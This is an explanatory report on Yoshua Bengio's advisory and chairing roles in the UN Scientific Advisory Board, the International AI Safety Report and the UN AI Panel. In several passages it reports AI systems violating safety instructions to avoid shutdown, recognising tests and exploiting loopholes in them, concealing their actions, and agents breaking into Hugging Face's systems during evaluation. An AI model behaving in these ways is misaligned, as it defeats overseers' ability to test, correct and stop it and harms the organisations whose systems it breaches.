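The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, cited the verification brief in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) when explaining what verification covers. It added that verification would be essential for turning voluntary principles into coordinated action. The Southern Voice article took its definition and categories from the deception brief. Both are signs of uptake, but one came from a UN agency and the other from an organisation in the Board's own network.

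The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme reported that Guterres, other UN leaders and the UN's representatives in individual countries had used the Board's work in their decisions, but it did not name any of those decisions. Its performance figures mostly measure output, such as nine briefs in 2025 against a target of six, and its managers reported neither an assessment nor a mid-term evaluation. Neither brief on AI appears to have led a government to announce a new policy.

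The verification brief also carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the UN or of scientists in general, and a second disclaimer covers its recommendations. The scientists can therefore discuss licences and chip controls that some member states would reject, and diplomats cannot present these ideas as UN policy.

### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. In early December the Security Council still had not agreed on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Guterres created the Board himself and calls it "my Scientific Advisory Board" on its website, so the next Secretary-General could probably close it.

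In 2017 Guterres's office shut down the 26-member science board he had inherited, after almost a year of uncertainty, according to Research Professional News' *UN science board axed* (2017). His spokesman said he would explore a new panel that reflected his own priorities, but creating it took another six years. Bengio's praise for the UN's unwavering dedication therefore overstated its record.

The International Science Council has asked the candidates to make science a permanent part of how the UN works. The council's open letter in IUPAP's *Science at the heart of global governance* (2026) credits the Board with "advancing shared understanding among UN leadership". The council belongs to the Board's network, so its assessment is not independent.

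The Board has some practical protection because its support programme, which was due to end in June 2026, now runs until 31 December 2027. However, the programme's managers still list secure funding among their problems. The UN AI Panel is more secure because the General Assembly created it, so a new Secretary-General cannot simply let it lapse.

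## The international assessments Bengio was asked to lead

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, the British government announced that it had commissioned Bengio to chair a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) described him as a Turing Award winner and a "member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board", but did not mention his seat on the advisory board of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce.

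The report was meant to synthesize evidence and identify priorities for new research, without making policy recommendations. In a statement in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio said that countries had to establish "the scientific lay of the land" before they could start working together. The project became a series, the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio has chaired every edition. In 2026 he also became co-chair of the UN AI Panel, which has a much broader scope than the report and started with almost no written procedure.

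### Who writes and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for the first report:

1. Bengio decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft from existing research. They may cite work that has not been through peer review, because the field moves quickly, but only if its quality is high.
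3. A panel of experts, nominated by governments, meets at least twice to comment on drafts. Bengio chairs the meetings.
4. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, he decides.
5. Panel members see a near-final version. Those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A government's nominee can therefore have an objection published but cannot have text removed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the panel's role in the 2026 edition as technical feedback only and wrote that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. This is consistent with the chair having the final say only if he rarely overrules the writers.

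AISI provides most of the secretariat, which helps recruit writers, collates comments and coordinates edits. The 2026 edition lists nine AISI staff and five from Bengio's own institute, Mila. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain will keep the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

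Bengio acknowledged in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the assessment was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC gives governments much more power, because they approve its summary for policymakers line by line. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The IPCC is also slow, with a full cycle taking six to seven years, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Bengio's procedure avoids both problems, but governments can disown the International AI Safety Report more easily than an IPCC summary, because none of them has approved its text line by line.

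### Three editions in 21 months

| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The interim figures come from *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues. The interim version was ready for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition was ready for a summit in Paris.

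AI changes quickly enough that even a yearly report can fall out of date. The January 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a chair's note calling one result a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the text was written. The team published an interim update in October 2025.

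In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards, partly because tests are simpler than real work. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, a concern that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board shared in its brief on deception a month later.

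In 2025, for example, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The tests did not confirm Amodei's 2023 prediction to the US Senate, but the companies could no longer dismiss it.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may commit governments to rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The report cannot say which mistake is worse because it does not make policy recommendations.

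### How the UN AI Panel came about

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that Guterres set up in October 2023, finished its work in 2024 with a report called *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report proposed a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue in which governments would discuss how to manage the technology.

The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no vote on the text, and the EU's speaker welcomed the consensus. The United States called for a vote on an unrelated resolution that morning and cast the only vote against it, so it could also have opposed the panel then.

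Desmarais (2026) reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Guterres recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by several UN bodies. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 to three-year terms. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

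Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the panel started with so little procedure because countries disagreed about the role of governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and in the choice of experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any way for governments to influence it. The negotiators settled for a vague text, which left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules themselves.

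### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

Much of the report concerns who holds the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. Hogarth had made the same complaint in 2023. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will obey instructions. In laboratory experiments, some systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

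Other findings are about who benefits from AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because an existing care network gave patients follow-up treatment. The panel cited one study in which employment fell by roughly 15% among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others, and a Danish study that found almost no effect. The panel took the contrast as evidence that institutions matter as well as technology, though the studies also looked at different groups of workers.

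The report was meant as a common starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the dialogue was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. But delegates had only five days to read the report. The panel's website offers the summary in all six UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so many delegations probably relied on the summary. The next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

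### A brief on a real incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three "came together in a real system".

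Seven months earlier, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio co-wrote, had said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The science changed less between the two statements than their wording suggests, because they define loss of control differently. In February the term meant that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, while in September it meant that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents that summer, so the incident would not have met the February definition.

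The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. It was more concerned about training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief appeared within months of the incident, as an unedited advance version. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

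### Bengio as advocate and chair

Bengio campaigns for international rules on AI, and he also has final say over the wording of a report that is supposed to be neutral about policy. He handles this by keeping the two roles separate. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, and made clear that he was speaking as a researcher. The 2025 edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not represent the chair's views. The 2026 disclaimer is weaker, stating that the report does not necessarily represent them.

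The separation is imperfect, because a disclaimer doesn't change who picked the writers. In the same interview, he also said that slow progress on managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which is close to a recommendation.

The report's contents are better evidence of neutrality than its labels. Besides the finding on loss of control, the 2026 edition said that AI progress might slow or plateau before 2030 and that economists disagree about the effect on jobs. Someone trying to alarm ministers would have left those points out. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, who share many of Bengio's fears, but also Narayanan, the critic of exaggerated claims. LeCun is not listed as a contributor.

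The choice of subject is harder to defend. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. Bengio's reasons were that uncertainty is greatest there and that the UN AI Panel would look at the wider effects. Both are sensible, but the narrower scope is also closer to what worries him most, and leaving topics out can steer readers even if every sentence in the report is fair.

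Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the UN report. They argue that it gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the harms of existing systems, and that this mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They name no one and do not question anyone's integrity, but they want an account of how the panel chose and ranked its subjects. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so they do not oppose the idea of having one.

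The criticism is partly fair. The preliminary report has sections on health, work, human rights and children, but its central warning is about safeguards and growing capabilities. Bengio has less formal power here than in the International AI Safety Report, because he shares the chair and no published rule gives him the final say. The lack of rules also means that readers cannot see who disagreed about what. The panel reported a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail, whereas a dissenter on the safety report's panel can ask for a footnote.

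The panel's funding raises a separate question about its independence. Tucker and colleagues list its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and object that the panel published neither the amounts nor its members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties make the case for full disclosure much stronger, though they would not show that anyone altered a finding, and the panel had just published a severe brief about an OpenAI incident.

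### Whether two panels are one too many

The assessments overlap a good deal. Both warn that models can recognise when they are being tested, and both describe an evidence dilemma in nearly the same terms. The UN AI Panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as a source, and four panel members besides Bengio had worked on the 2025 edition: Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Hoda Heidari. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two bodies as two independent opinions.

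The UN AI Panel looks at opportunities as well as risks and devotes much more space to poorer countries and neglected languages than the International AI Safety Report does. The report is narrower but examines subjects that the panel may have to avoid. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI, and the panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. Bengio and his colleagues can assess those dangers in full in the report.

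### Which states support them

The General Assembly approved the UN AI Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. Britain voiced no objection but urged the members to agree on working procedures and publish them.

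The International AI Safety Report lost American support in the same month. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of countries that nominate its panel as 29. There had been 30, and the missing country is the United States. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 still listed a lawyer from the US Commerce Department as a member. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. They do not appear to have given a reason. They may have disliked the content, but the vote at the UN and their withdrawal from other international bodies that winter suggest a more general policy.

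American scientists have stayed involved, with several working on the 2026 edition and two sitting on the UN AI Panel. The American government's absence matters less for the assessments than for what happens after them, because most of the leading companies are under its jurisdiction. China, the other main developer, nominated an expert to one body and voted for the other.

### From the advisory seats to the chairs

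The British announcement is the clearest link between Bengio's 2023 seats and these later roles, because it used his UN seat as a credential. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice repeated the wording and still had it after an update in July 2025. The seat evidently helped to present him to other countries. It is unclear whether it helped him get the job, since he also had the Turing Award and had just reviewed the discussion paper for the summit. Officials may have left out the Taskforce's board because a UN title looked more neutral than a seat on the host's own panel.

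The staff also overlapped. The Taskforce became AISI, which ran the secretariat. Narayanan and John McDermid, two of the seven people who reviewed the British paper with Bengio, became senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the 2025 edition thanks Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's first frontier AI researcher.

Guterres appointed Bengio to the UN's Scientific Advisory Board in 2023 and recommended him for the UN AI Panel in 2026. Amandeep Gill sat on that board with Bengio, was the UN's nominee to the panel for the International AI Safety Report, and now coordinates the UN AI Panel's secretariat. Both Guterres and Gill had ample chance to judge Bengio's work, but neither appears to have said publicly that his board seat was a reason to choose him. Bengio's biography on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page does not mention the seat.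 By 2026 he had a more relevant qualification, because the British government had already chosen him to lead the International AI Safety Report, the closest existing equivalent to the UN panel's work.
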